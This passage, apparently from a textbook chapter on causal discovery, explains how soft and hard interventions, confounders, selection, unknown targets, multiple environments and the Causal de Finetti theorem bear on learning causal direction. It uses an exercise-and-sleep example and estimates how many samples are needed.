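The result about soft interventions requires baseline data. Yang and colleagues show this with a counterexample that has two variables and a soft intervention on each, but no baseline data.

Suppose nobody carried out the original survey. One large group of people gets gym passes, and another gets free earplugs, which are a soft intervention on sleep. Chance decides who goes into which group. Afterwards the two groups look like this:

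| | Gym passes | Earplugs |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises, sleeps well | 0.600 | 0.36 |
| Exercises, sleeps badly | 0.200 | 0.04 |
| Does not exercise, sleeps well | 0.067 | 0.39 |
| Does not exercise, sleeps badly | 0.133 | 0.21 |

Two explanations fit these numbers exactly:

- **Exercise causes sleep.** At first, 40% of people exercised, and 75% of exercisers and 33% of others slept well. The passes raised the share who exercise to 80%. The earplugs raised the shares who sleep well to 90% and 65%.
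- **Sleep causes exercise.** At first, 67% of people slept well, and 48% of good sleepers and 16% of bad sleepers exercised. The passes raised the shares who exercise to 90% and 60%. The earplugs raised the share who sleep well to 75%.

The same method produces two explanations for any pair of tables. The X→Y model takes its original P(X) from the earplug group and its P(Y|X) from the gym-pass group. The Y→X model takes its P(Y) from the gym-pass group and its P(X|Y) from the earplug group. In each model, the interventions can then account for everything else.

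The gym-pass group would not work as the baseline, because the groups differ both in how people come to exercise and in how they come to sleep. F would therefore have arrows into both X and Y. All three variables would then be directly linked, so there would be no v-structure to reveal the direction.

In the missing baseline, half of all people slept well under the first explanation, and two thirds did under the second. A third group that received nothing would therefore show which explanation is correct. A group that received a larger or smaller discount on gym membership would also show this, because it would differ from the gym-pass group only in how people come to exercise.

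Hard interventions do not have this problem. Hauser and Bühlmann point out that a hard intervention on each variable in turn settles the direction without baseline data. If exercise causes sleep, the two will be correlated when chance determines who exercises, but not when chance determines who sleeps well. If a hard intervention on exercise alone leaves no correlation, we cannot tell without a baseline whether sleep affects exercise or the two are unrelated.

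### When there may be a confounder

So far, we have considered only X→Y and Y→X. Now suppose that half of the people work night shifts, which may affect exercise, sleep or both. The next table compares four structures that all produce the original survey data. It shows what happens if we give everyone a gym pass, or if we instead hand out earplugs and the share of good sleepers rises to 75%.

| Structure | P(Y=1) after passes | P(Y=1 given X=1) after passes | P(Y=1 given X=0) after passes | P(X=1) after earplugs |
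|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, for comparison | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.4 |
| Exercise causes sleep | 0.667 | 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.4 |
| Sleep causes exercise | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Shift work causes both | 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Exercise causes sleep, and shift work affects both | 0.63 | 0.7125 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

In the row where shift work alone causes both, the passes raise the share who exercise from 65% to 92.5% among day workers and from 15% to 67.5% among night workers. The resulting table is the same one we would get if sleep caused exercise. In both structures, the passes change who exercises but do not affect sleep.

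Intervening on sleep shows whether sleep causes exercise or shift work causes both. If sleep causes exercise, the earplugs raise the share who exercise from 40% to 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 50%. If shift work causes both, the share stays at 40%. A researcher with only the gym-pass results can conclude that exercise does not affect sleep, but cannot tell which of these two explanations is right.

The last row of the table assumes that 60% of day workers and 20% of night workers exercise at baseline, and that the passes raise these shares to 90% and 70%. Exercise raises the share who sleep well from 60% to 80% among day workers and from 20% to 60% among night workers. With these numbers, the passes change both P(Y) and P(Y|X). We can infer from the change in P(Y) that exercise affects sleep, and from the change in P(Y|X) that something else also links exercise and sleep.

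We can also estimate the size of the effect. Economists call a variable such as F an instrument. Scheines notes that in linear models, instruments give the right effect even if there is a confounder. We divide the change in good sleep by the change in exercise, which gives 0.13 / 0.4 = 0.325. This is the average effect on the people who took up exercise because of the passes. The baseline survey would have given a larger estimate, since the probability of sleeping well was 0.417 higher for exercisers than for others.

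*Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Variables from Soft Interventions* (Kocaoglu, Jaber and colleagues, 2019) extended the theory of equivalence to graphs with confounders. In these graphs, soft interventions no longer always match hard ones. *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs from Hard Interventions* (Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu, 2025) shows this with a three-variable example.

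Suppose exercise affects sleep, sleep affects mood, and stress affects both sleep and mood, but nobody has measured stress. We want to know whether exercise also affects mood directly. A hard intervention on sleep would cut the path through sleep, so any remaining correlation between exercise and mood would have to come from a direct effect. A soft intervention on sleep leaves the path open, so the correlation would remain with or without a direct effect. With only exercise and sleep, soft interventions on both variables, together with baseline data, are enough to distinguish every combination of one causal direction and a possible confounder.

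### What fails without each assumption

#### The mechanism must change

If nobody uses the passes, the second survey will look like the first, and both causal directions will still fit the data. An analyst should therefore first check whether more people exercise. If they don't, the lack of improvement in sleep is not evidence that exercise has no effect on it.

#### The passes must not affect sleep in any other way

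Suppose sleep causes exercise, but the passes come with a voucher for a better mattress. The mattresses raise the share of good sleepers from 50% to 67%, and the passes raise the share who exercise to 90% among good sleepers and 60% among bad sleepers. The resulting table is the same one we would see if exercise caused sleep and the passes came without a voucher.

This is an unlucky choice of numbers, but other side effects would usually also mislead us, because they would tend to change both P(Y) and P(Y|X). That looks the same as an effect of exercise combined with a confounder.

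Scheines calls such interventions "fat-hand" and thinks a direct side effect on Y invalidates the inference. If the side effect works through something we can measure, we can still correct for it, for example by comparing only people who did not change their mattress.

#### The surveys must be comparable

If the first survey is in a noisy summer and the second in a quiet autumn, sleep may improve for reasons unrelated to the passes. The same can happen if only people who sleep badly get passes.

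We can avoid this by giving passes to a randomly chosen half of the population and surveying both halves at the same time. The intervention is still soft because only the passes are assigned at random, not exercise itself.

#### The effects must not cancel out

The earlier proof shows that exact cancellation is impossible when both variables have two values, but it becomes possible if we record three levels of exercise. Suppose that 50% of people who do no exercise sleep well, compared with 80% of moderate exercisers and 20% of people who train very hard. The passes lead a fifth of the population to take up exercise. Half of these people exercise moderately and half train very hard, so 50% of them sleep well, the same as before.

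In this case, P(Y) and P(Y|X) both stay the same, so a change in exercise alone can explain the data under either X→Y or Y→X. The passes therefore don't settle the direction, even though exercise strongly affects sleep. Tian and Pearl rule this case out by assuming "influentiality", meaning that a change to one variable alters the marginal distribution of everything it affects. Yang and colleagues make the same assumption for their algorithm.

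Exact cancellation should be rare because it requires the numbers to balance perfectly. Near-cancellation is a bigger problem in practice, because a small change in P(Y) is hard to detect.

#### We must know the target

The passes clearly target exercise, but with other interventions, such as a new drug, we might not know which mechanism changes. *Causal Discovery from Soft Interventions with Unknown Targets* (Jaber, Kocaoglu and colleagues, 2020) studies what can be learned in that situation.

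### When only some people enter the data

All the examples above assume that the surveys represent the whole population. Researchers often study a selected group instead, and some have recently found that selection can make the result of an intervention suggest the wrong causal direction. The error depends on whether selection happens before or after the intervention.

#### Selection before the intervention

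In *When Selection Meets Intervention*, Dai, Ng and colleagues (2025) imagine a trial of a drug that lowers blood glucose in people with Alzheimer's disease. In their invented example, glucose and hearing scores both run from 1 to 2 in the general population and are unrelated. People get the disease only if their two scores add up to at least 3, so the scores are negatively correlated among patients.

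The drug lowers every patient's glucose score by 0.5 and has no effect on hearing. Before treatment, patients with a glucose score of 1.4 have hearing scores between 1.6 and 2. After treatment, the patients with a glucose score of 1.4 are those who started at 1.9, and their hearing scores range from 1.1 to 2.

The intervention on glucose leaves the distribution of hearing the same but changes the distribution of hearing given glucose. A standard analysis would conclude that hearing affects glucose. A second intervention, on hearing, would leave glucose unchanged and so show that this conclusion is wrong. Together, the two results would look the same as those for a confounder.

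Selection before an intervention can also create new correlations. In another example, shrubs attract birds and birds eat pests, but an ecologist studies only fields with many pests. At baseline, the number of shrubs is independent of the number of pests in fields with equally many birds. After the ecologist plants more shrubs, this independence no longer holds, which wrongly suggests that shrubs affect pests directly. Dai and colleagues show that adding F to the usual graph cannot explain this pattern. Their graph also includes the values that each field had before the intervention, when the selection took place.

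#### Selection after the intervention

In *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-Treatment Selection*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) study data that leave out some cases after the intervention. For example, researchers running gene experiments often discard cells that fail quality control, and some analyses of clinical trials include only patients who attended most of their visits. This selection can look like an effect of X on Y.

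Suppose exercise and sleep are independent, and half of all people sleep well. People decide whether to answer the survey at these rates:

| | Sleeps well | Sleeps badly |
|---|---|---|
| Exercises | 45% | 15% |
| Does not exercise | 20% | 40% |

If 40% of the population exercises, the answers reproduce the original exercise table exactly. If the passes then raise that share to 80%, the share of good sleepers among respondents rises from 50% to 67%, while P(Y|X) stays the same. Nobody's sleep has changed, but these are the results we would expect if exercise caused sleep.

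Intervening on sleep helps here too. If earplugs raise the share of good sleepers in the population to 75%, the share of respondents who exercise rises from 40% to 50%. Each variable now seems to affect the other, which is impossible in a causal graph without cycles, so selection must be involved. However, this reasoning assumes no feedback. If exercise and sleep affect each other over time, both interventions will have effects without any selection.

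*Distinguishability of causal structures under latent confounding and selection* (Carey, Ansanelli and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler case to show how this kind of selection differs from a confounder. Someone tosses two fair coins and keeps only the pairs that match. If they set the first coin to heads, the second is heads in every pair they keep. If the coins matched because of a common cause, setting the first would not affect the second. The paper also describes exactly which structures no intervention on the observed variables can distinguish. For instance, no such intervention could reveal a hidden intermediate step between exercise and sleep.

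#### Confounding and selection together

Hou, Park and Li (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables*, allow for confounders and for selection after a soft intervention. Without either problem, intervening on all but one of the variables in a graph is enough. They prove that with both problems, intervening on every variable is always enough to identify a certain summary graph, and in the worst case it is necessary. For exercise and sleep, this means two interventions instead of one.

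Even then, an arrow from exercise to sleep in the summary graph has a weaker meaning than usual. It means that exercise affects sleep or who stays in the data, and that sleep affects neither exercise nor who stays in the data.

For example, suppose shift work affects both exercise and sleep, as in the third structure of the confounder table, and everyone who exercises answers the survey but only half of the others do. After the passes, the share of good sleepers among respondents falls from 57% to 53%, although nobody's sleep has changed. P(Y|X) changes too. Earplugs would not change the share of respondents who exercise. Soft interventions on both variables therefore suggest that exercise affects sleep and that there is also a confounder.

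Hard interventions would expose the error, because half of the respondents would sleep well whether we made everyone exercise or stopped everyone from exercising. Luo, Li and colleagues' algorithm similarly compares two hard interventions to find cases where a confounder and selection together look like a causal effect.

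## Identifying direction when the target of the change is unknown

We knew that the free gym passes targeted exercise, but often the target of a change is unknown. Two towns might get different results from the same survey, or one town might get different results when it repeats the survey ten years later, without anyone knowing which mechanism differs. Researchers call each such time or place an environment. Data from two environments can still reveal the causal direction if there is no confounder and only one mechanism differs between them.

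### Two towns that differ in one mechanism

Suppose the first town has the original exercise table. The second could differ from it in four ways:

| How the second town differs | P(X=1) | P(Y=1 given X=1) | P(Y=1 given X=0) | P(Y=1) | P(X=1 given Y=1) | P(X=1 given Y=0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town, for comparison | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| X→Y, different P(X) | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
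| X→Y, different P(Y given X) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.545 | 0.118 |
| Y→X, different P(Y) | 0.48 | 0.875 | 0.538 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Y→X, different P(X given Y) | 0.8 | 0.5625 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

In each case, only one of the distributions P(X), P(Y|X), P(Y) and P(X|Y) is the same in both towns, and it belongs to the true factorisation. An unchanged P(X) or P(Y|X) therefore indicates X→Y, and an unchanged P(Y) or P(X|Y) indicates Y→X.

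To see why this holds more generally, let F be 0 for people in the first town and 1 for people in the second. The four cases are then F→X→Y, F→Y←X, F→Y→X and F→X←Y. Any two of these graphs differ in their skeleton or their v-structures, so no two are Markov equivalent.

*Permutation-Based Causal Structure Learning with Unknown Intervention Targets* (Squires, Wang and Uhler, 2019) shows how to find the target as well. Its main application is gene editing, which can cut DNA at unknown places besides the intended one. The method treats a variable as a target if its distribution changes no matter which other variables we condition on. Exercise (X) is therefore a target if both P(X) and P(X|Y) change, and sleep (Y) is a target if both P(Y) and P(Y|X) change. If every real target passes this test and baseline data are available, we can distinguish exactly the same graphs as we could if we knew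 the targets.

Tian and Pearl proposed learning from spontaneous changes such as epidemics, natural disasters and labour disputes. Their method uses historical knowledge of which mechanism changed, then checks which marginal distributions changed. Without that knowledge, the marginals identify the causal direction only when the effect's mechanism changes, because the cause's marginal then stays the same. When the cause's mechanism changes, both marginals usually change, and we have to compare the conditionals too.

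Jaber and colleagues extended the theory of unknown targets to graphs with confounders. According to *Bayesian Causal Discovery from Unknown General Interventions* (Mascaro and Castelletti, 2023), Castelletti and Peluso developed a Bayesian method for hard interventions on normally distributed variables. Mascaro and Castelletti's own method also covers interventions that give a variable new causes, such as a rule that limits traffic when the air is bad. Covering such interventions adds little for two variables. If exercise affects sleep, a new arrow from sleep to exercise would create a cycle unless the old arrow disappeared, and then both mechanisms would have changed.

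### When both marginals stay the same

Suppose that in the second town 40% of people exercise and 50% sleep well, as in the first, but only 25% do both instead of 30%. The X→Y model can explain this by a change in P(Y|X) alone, from 0.75 and 0.333 to 0.625 and 0.417. The Y→X model can explain it by a change in P(X|Y) alone, from 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.3. Since each model needs only one change, the comparison does not distinguish them. For two linked yes-or-no variables with no empty cells in their tables, the only exception is this case, where the overall percentage for each variable stays the same. Knowing which variable the change targeted would show the direction.

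Squires and colleagues give a version with normal distributions. X has variance 1, and the rule for Y changes from X plus noise with variance 1 to 0.5X plus noise with variance 1.75. Y has variance 2 before and after the change. The same data can be explained by a model in which Y affects X and the rule for X changes from 0.5Y plus noise with variance 0.5 to 0.25Y plus noise with variance 0.875.

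Such exact matches should be rare in nature, but an analyst can create one by accident. Standardising each town's data separately gives both variables mean 0 and variance 1 in both towns. If the variables are normally distributed, their marginal distributions then match across towns and only the correlation can differ, which is consistent with either causal direction.

### Why changes have to be sparse

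If both mechanisms may change, either direction can explain any two data sets. For example, if exercise is the cause and the second town has twice as many exercisers, the Y→X model still fits perfectly, provided that P(Y=1) rose from 0.5 to 0.667, P(X=1|Y=1) from 0.6 to 0.9, and P(X=1|Y=0) from 0.2 to 0.6. Such values can always be found because the second town's table, like any other, factorises in both directions. In the graph, F now points to both X and Y, as it did when we compared the gym-pass and earplug groups without a baseline.

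X→Y is preferable because it needs one change instead of two. Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf formalise this preference in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that some mechanisms, but not all, differ between environments. For two variables, this means exactly one mechanism differs.

The hypothesis is easier to accept if mechanisms change independently of each other. Two unrelated changes, one in how well people sleep and one in how sleep affects their decision to exercise, would be very unlikely to leave P(Y|X) unchanged. An invariant distribution is therefore good evidence of the causal direction, but if all four distributions differ, we learn nothing about it.

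Perry and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity is hard to verify and "not a fact". They suggest that whether it holds depends on how detailed the model is. The microscopic laws of physics do not shift between environments, but a model with a few broad variables leaves out many causes, so all of its mechanisms may shift. Exercise and sleep are broad variables, so two towns that differ in age, income and climate probably differ at least slightly in both mechanisms.

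In practice, the result depends on which changes are large enough to detect. Perry and colleagues simulated pairs of variables with 500 observations in each of two environments. Kernel-based tests, which can detect many kinds of dependence, worked best. They usually found the direction when one mechanism had changed and left it undecided when both or neither had. A test that assumed linear relationships did no better than chance when the effect's mechanism changed.

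When X was the cause and the noise was multiplicative, the tests often missed changes in P(Y|X). They could therefore find the true direction even when both mechanisms had changed, contrary to the theory for unlimited data. But missing a change in P(Y) or P(X|Y) could favour the wrong direction.

Newer methods make the same assumption in a different form. *SCOUT* (Turkoglu, Sethuraman and Fekri, 2026) uses neural networks to learn a causal graph and the unknown targets together, and it allows feedback between variables. Its training objective penalises each additional target, so it favours explanations with few changes. It also assumes that there are no confounders.

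### Comparing more than two environments

With more environments, we can compare them in pairs and count how many distributions change in each factorisation. Perry and colleagues call this count the Mechanism Shift Score and prove that no other graph has a lower score than the true graph. If exercise (X) causes sleep (Y), a pair of towns that differ in one mechanism adds 1 to the score of X→Y and 2 to the score of Y→X. A pair that differs in both mechanisms adds 2 to each score.

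Pooling all the data first can hide this evidence. Suppose towns A and B differ only in how many people exercise (X), while B and C differ only in how exercise affects sleep (Y). P(Y|X) is the same in A and B, and P(X) is the same in B and C, so both comparisons point to X→Y. Across all three towns, both P(X) and P(Y|X) vary, so the pooled data no longer identify the direction.

How quickly the evidence builds up depends on how often mechanisms change. Suppose each mechanism differs between any two towns with probability ρ, independently of the other. Two towns then differ in exactly one mechanism with probability

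2ρ(1 − ρ)

The chance that a pair of towns is informative is 50% if ρ is 0.5, and 18% if ρ is 0.1 or 0.9. With ten towns split into five pairs, the chance that at least one pair is informative is 97% if ρ is 0.5, and 63% if ρ is 0.1 or 0.9. As the number of environments grows, the probability of identifying the direction approaches 1, provided that each mechanism sometimes changes and sometimes stays the same.

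### How a confounder misleads the test

Now suppose that exercise and sleep do not affect each other, and that shift work causes the correlation between them. Half of the people in the first town work nights, with the same rates of exercise and good sleep as before. The second town differs in one respect:

| How the second town differs | P(X=1) | P(Y=1 given X=1) | P(Y=1) | P(X=1 given Y=1) | Direction the test suggests |
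|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town, for comparison | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.6 | – |
| More day and night workers exercise | 0.8 | 0.5625 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Y→X |
| Half of night workers sleep well, up from 10% | 0.4 | 0.825 | 0.7 | 0.471 | X→Y |
| Only 20% of people work nights | 0.55 | 0.856 | 0.74 | 0.636 | None |

When exercise rates rise to their levels after the gym passes, P(Y) does not change, so the test suggests that sleep affects exercise. When night workers sleep better instead, P(X) does not change, so the test suggests that exercise affects sleep. Both answers are wrong, even though only one mechanism changed each time.

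A third town could expose the mistake if one comparison between towns pointed to X→Y and another to Y→X. Two towns allow only one comparison, so no such conflict could appear.

Perry and colleagues allow hidden common causes that are constant within each environment, such as a town's climate. They call this assumption pseudo-causal sufficiency. A hidden common cause such as shift work violates it, because shift work varies between people in the same town.

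If we know the direction, a single change can help us identify the size of the effect despite a confounder. *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments* (2025) studies a linear model of a treatment and its outcome with a confounder. Data from one environment do not identify the size of the treatment's effect, but data from two do if exactly one parameter differs between them and some mild conditions hold. If the noise in both the treatment and the confounder changes, the effect is no longer identifiable.

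### Changing the noise but not the function

Besides sparsity, another assumption that can separate the directions is that the function linking the variables stays fixed while the noise varies. For continuous exercise and sleep scores, let Y = X + noise in both towns. In the first town, X and the noise each have variance 1. In the second, X has variance 4 and the noise has variance 2, so both P(X) and P(Y|X) have changed.

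The weight on X is 1 in both towns. In the reversed model, the weight on Y is 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5 in the first town and 4 / (4 + 2) = 0.667 in the second. Only the X→Y model's weight is the same in both towns, which favours that model. If both variances had doubled, the reversed weight would also have stayed the same, and the comparison would not have distinguished the two models.

*On the Identifiability of Causal Graphs with the Invariance Principle* (2025) extends this idea to nonlinear functions. It proves that two sufficiently different environments, in addition to the original one, identify the causal graph if the noise is normally distributed and the model is invertible, meaning that the observed variables determine the noise. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) removes the normality requirement. These theorems need few environments, but they assume that causal effects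 are the same in all of them, so they would not apply if exercise improved sleep more in one town than in another.

### The Causal de Finetti theorem

A third approach lets both mechanisms vary in every environment, as long as they vary independently and there are many environments. *Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) derives this approach from the idea of exchangeable data.

As the urn example showed, the order of exchangeable observations does not matter, but they need not be independent. Independent draws from one fixed distribution, known as i.i.d. data, are a special case of exchangeable data. Answers from an unfamiliar town are like draws from the urn because they all depend on how common exercise is there.

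Bruno de Finetti proved in 1931 that an infinite exchangeable sequence of yes-or-no answers behaves as if someone first drew a hidden parameter θ at random, then drew every answer independently given θ. Guo and colleagues prove a version for pairs of answers. Suppose the pairs are exchangeable and, for every n,

Y₁, …, Yₙ are independent of Xₙ₊₁ given X₁, …, Xₙ

Then there are two independent hidden parameters, θ for P(X) and ψ for P(Y|X), such that

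P(x₁, y₁, …, x_N, y_N) = ∫∫ ∏ p(yₙ | xₙ, ψ) p(xₙ | θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ)

The product runs over all N pairs, and μ and ν are the distributions of θ and ψ. The condition means that once we know whether some residents exercise, learning whether another resident exercises does not help us predict how the first group sleeps. Guo and colleagues' example is a hospital where symptoms determine diagnoses. If we know a patient's symptoms, another patient's symptoms do not help us predict the first patient's diagnosis.

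#### An asymmetry between towns

Suppose exercise affects sleep in a large number of towns. In half of the towns, 10% of people exercise, and in the other half, 70% do. Independently of this, half of the towns are quiet and half are noisy. In quiet towns, 80% of people who exercise sleep well, compared with 40% of those who don't. In noisy towns, the figures are 70% and 27%.

| Town | P(X=1) | P(Y=1 given X=1) | P(Y=1) | P(X=1 given Y=1) |
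|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet, little exercise | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Noisy, little exercise | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Quiet, much exercise | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Noisy, much exercise | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.57 | 0.86 |

Knowing how many people exercise in a town does not help us guess how well its exercisers sleep. In the other factorisation, the two parts are related. In towns with more good sleepers, a larger share of those sleepers tends to exercise, because the number of people who exercise affects both quantities.

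Combining equal numbers of people from every kind of town reproduces the original exercise table. If we surveyed only one person per town, the answers would be i.i.d. draws from that table and would not reveal the direction. Two people per town are enough to show the asymmetry. We call their answers X₁, Y₁ and X₂, Y₂.

- If exercise causes sleep, X₁ is independent of Y₂ given X₂. In the example, 75% of exercisers sleep well whether or not the other person exercises.
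- If sleep causes exercise, X₁ is independent of Y₂ given Y₁. This fails in the example. When the first person sleeps well, the second sleeps well 60% of the time if the first exercises, and 45% of the time if not.

If all towns had the same mechanisms, the data would be i.i.d. The two people's answers would then be unrelated, so both independences would hold and the theorem could not identify the direction.

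#### How the test performed

Guo and colleagues test both of these independences. They also test whether X₁ and Y₁ are independent, which would mean the variables are unrelated. They choose the explanation whose test has the highest p-value, meaning the one with the least evidence against it.

In one simulation, X is 1 with probability θ, and Y is a copy of X that flips with probability ψ. Each environment has its own θ and ψ, drawn independently from a distribution with mean 1/4, and provides two observations. The simulation ran the test 100 times for each number of environments from 100 to 4,000, in steps of 100. The share of correct answers approached 100% as the number of environments grew.

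This confirms the theorem under ideal conditions, since the simulated mechanisms varied independently and there was no confounder. Real towns may not meet these conditions. If quiet towns also have more parks, θ and ψ will be related and both independence conditions may fail, but the test will still return one of its three explanations. Guo and colleagues state that exchangeable data do not distinguish further between models with hidden confounders.

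The test also needs far more environments than most studies have. Guo and colleagues used 10,000 for graphs with three variables and 100,000 for graphs with four. They acknowledge that using only two observations per environment is wasteful, and they suggest looking for methods that need fewer environments when each has more data.

*Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) applies the same framework to representation learning, which aims to recover hidden variables. It finds that exchangeable but non-i.i.d. data are important there too.

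### Are real cause-effect pairs exchangeable?

Brogueira and Figueiredo (2025), in *Rethinking Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability*, object that we cannot test the asymmetry on a single exchangeable sequence, because we see each variable only once. They note that Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming many environments, which resemble a large number of very mild interventions. The objection is correct for a single town, where we see only one value of θ and one of ψ however many residents we survey.

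The Tübingen pairs were classified by looking for plausible hidden variables in each pair. Most were classified as exchangeable, and only 10.3% of the collection, by weight, as i.i.d. The i.i.d. pairs include measurements of a rolling ball and of light from a block of LEDs, where the experimenters had tried to exclude outside influences.

To see how realistic their simulated pairs were, they compared nine existing methods' accuracy on the simulated and real pairs. Because they had tuned the simulation to these results, they also checked each method after leaving it out of the tuning. The average gap between simulated and real accuracy was then 5.2 percentage points, compared with 7.4 to 18.4 points for four older simulated collections. Their neural network, SynthNN, averaged 67.0% accuracy on the real pairs. A similar network that another team had trained directly on the Tübingen pairs reached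 73.3%.

These results do not show that the real data are exchangeable without being i.i.d. Brogueira and Figueiredo treat pairs such as age and height as exchangeable because genes also affect height. But if genes vary independently between people, a random sample of people is still i.i.d. The asymmetry in the Causal de Finetti theorem comes instead from hidden parameters that everyone in an environment shares.

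## How many interventional samples are needed

With unlimited data, a soft intervention on one variable is enough to determine the causal direction. The number of participants a real trial needs depends on how much the intervention changes the other variable and how well we know the baseline.

### Fifty-three people

Suppose we know the baseline exactly, exercise does cause good sleep, and the gym passes again raise the share of people who exercise from 40% to 80%. The X→Y model must keep P(Y|X) at its baseline values, and the Y→X model must keep P(Y) at its baseline values. We give each model the best-fitting values for the distribution that the passes may change.

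Let P be the distribution before the passes and P′ the one after. The X→Y model now matches P′ exactly. For a person with answers x and y, the probability under the X→Y model divided by the probability under the Y→X model is

P′(x,y) / (P(y) P′(x|y)) = P′(y) / P(y)

Only the person's sleep matters. A good sleeper multiplies the odds for X→Y by (2/3) / (1/2) = 4/3, and a bad sleeper multiplies them by (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3. Since two thirds of people now sleep well, the logarithm of the odds rises on average by

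2/3 × ln(4/3) + 1/3 × ln(2/3) = 0.0566 nats per person

Each person adds an average of 0.0566 nats of evidence, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new distribution of sleep from the old one. If the two directions start out equally likely, reaching odds of 20 to 1 takes ln 20 = 2.996 nats, or about 53 people (2.996 / 0.0566).

If sleep causes exercise instead, the X→Y model fails because P(Y|X) has changed. Each person provides 0.0697 nats of evidence against that model on average, so 43 people are enough.

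These figures are averages, and individual results vary by chance. With 53 people, the odds reach 20 to 1 only about half the time, and there is an 8% chance that they favour the wrong direction by 2 to 1 or more. To have an 80% chance of reaching 20 to 1, an experiment needs about 100 people, and for a 95% chance it needs about 180.

No method could do much better on average. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *FOCUS*, prove a lower bound for any method that gives a wrong answer with probability at most δ. The average number of samples is at least

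[(1 − δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ) + δ ln(δ/(1 − δ))] / C

where C is the information per sample that the best experiment can guarantee against the alternative that is hardest to rule out. Their theorem is about linear models with normal noise, but the same reasoning applies to the gym passes. For an error rate of 5%, the numerator is 2.65 nats, so if exercise causes sleep, any method needs at least 47 people on average.

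### Stronger interventions and larger baselines

If exercise causes sleep and we know the baseline, the number of people depends heavily on how many of them change their behaviour:

| Intervention | Good sleepers afterwards | Nats per person | People for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes raise exercise to 50% | 54.2% | 0.0035 | 862 |
| Passes raise exercise to 80% | 66.7% | 0.0566 | 53 |
| Everyone has to exercise | 75% | 0.1308 | 23 |

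For small changes, the evidence per person grows with the square of the change in sleep. An experiment whose passes raise exercise by 10 percentage points instead of 40 therefore needs about 16 times as many people.

In practice, we also have to estimate the baseline from a survey. The Y→X model then only has to give P(Y) the same value in both surveys, and it can choose a compromise between them. This makes it harder to rule out:

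| Size of the baseline survey | People needed after the passes |
|---|---|
| A tenth of the later survey | 563 |
| The same as the later survey | 104 |
| Ten times the later survey | 58 |
| Unlimited | 53 |

Observational data therefore make each interventional sample more informative, but the added benefit shrinks as the baseline grows. Replacing a baseline of equal size with one ten times as large reduces the number of people needed by 46, and an infinite baseline reduces it by only five more.

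### Variables with many possible values

Acharya and colleagues study this trade-off when X and Y can each take k values. They allow three structures: X→Y, Y→X, and a confounder with no effect in either direction. They aim to identify the correct one with probability at least 2/3. Repeating the test can reduce the probability of error to any chosen δ, and the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

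They measure dependence by the total variation distance between the joint distribution and the product of its marginals, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding cells. They assume that this distance is greater than ε. In the exercise table, each of the four cells differs by 0.1 from its value under independence, so the distance is 0.2.

Let m₁ be the number of observational samples. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of interventional samples is:

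| Observational samples | Interventional samples |
|---|---|
| None | The larger of k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and √k/ε² |
| From k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) to k | The larger of k/(√m₁·ε²) and √k/ε² |
| From k to k²/ε² | At most √k/ε² |
| More than k²/ε² | 1/ε² |

In the second row, four times as many observational samples can halve the number of interventional ones. For example, with a million possible values, ε = 0.2, and constants ignored, the formulas give about 85,000 interventional samples with no observational data, 50,000 with 250,000 observational samples, and 25,000 with a million. The last row requires only 25 interventional samples, but 25 trillion observational ones.

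Acharya and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on these numbers by more than constant and logarithmic factors, except in the third row, where they leave open whether extra observational data could help. The rows are separate cases only when ε is greater than 1/k^(1/4). For weaker dependence, √k/ε² applies up to the last row.

#### Closeness testing

When we set X to some value x, Y follows P(Y|X=x) if X causes Y and P(Y) if not. We therefore need to tell whether two sets of samples came from the same distribution or from two distributions at least a certain distance apart, which statisticians call closeness testing.

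A closeness test can count how often the same value appears in both sets and compare that with how often values repeat within each set, without estimating all k probabilities. Repeats start to appear after roughly √k samples, for the same reason that two people in a fairly small group often share a birthday. The test can therefore work with far fewer than k interventional samples.

Choosing x is harder. Most values of X may shift Y slightly, or a few may shift it a lot. A large shift takes few samples to detect, but a randomly chosen value of X will rarely produce one. To cover every case, the algorithm tests many values of X with a few samples each and a few values with many samples each. This takes about as many samples as if we had known the size of the shift in advance, and the number of values tested depends on ε but not on k.

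Without observational data, P(Y) is unknown, so the algorithm sets X to two different values and compares the results. It needs typical values of X, which it gets by intervening on Y and recording X, because intervening on Y does not change P(X) if X causes Y.

#### Why one intervention can be enough

With more than about k²/ε² observational samples, we can find a value x for which P(Y|X=x) clearly differs from P(Y) and estimate both distributions accurately. When we then set X to x, Y must follow one of these two distributions, and about 1/ε² interventional samples will show which.

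In the exercise table, making people exercise is the better intervention because it requires fewer people. If exercise causes good sleep, making everyone exercise would raise the share of good sleepers from 50% to 75%, and it would take 23 people to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of that direction. Stopping everyone from exercising would lower the share only to 33%, and it would take 53 people to reach the same odds.

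Acharya and colleagues state that their algorithm needs only one distinct intervention here. But if X has no effect, ruling out a confounder takes a second intervention, on Y.

However many observational samples we have, we still need at least on the order of 1/ε² interventional samples to tell apart two distributions that differ by ε. We can use observational samples to work out exactly what each structure predicts, but we need interventional samples to find out which prediction is right.

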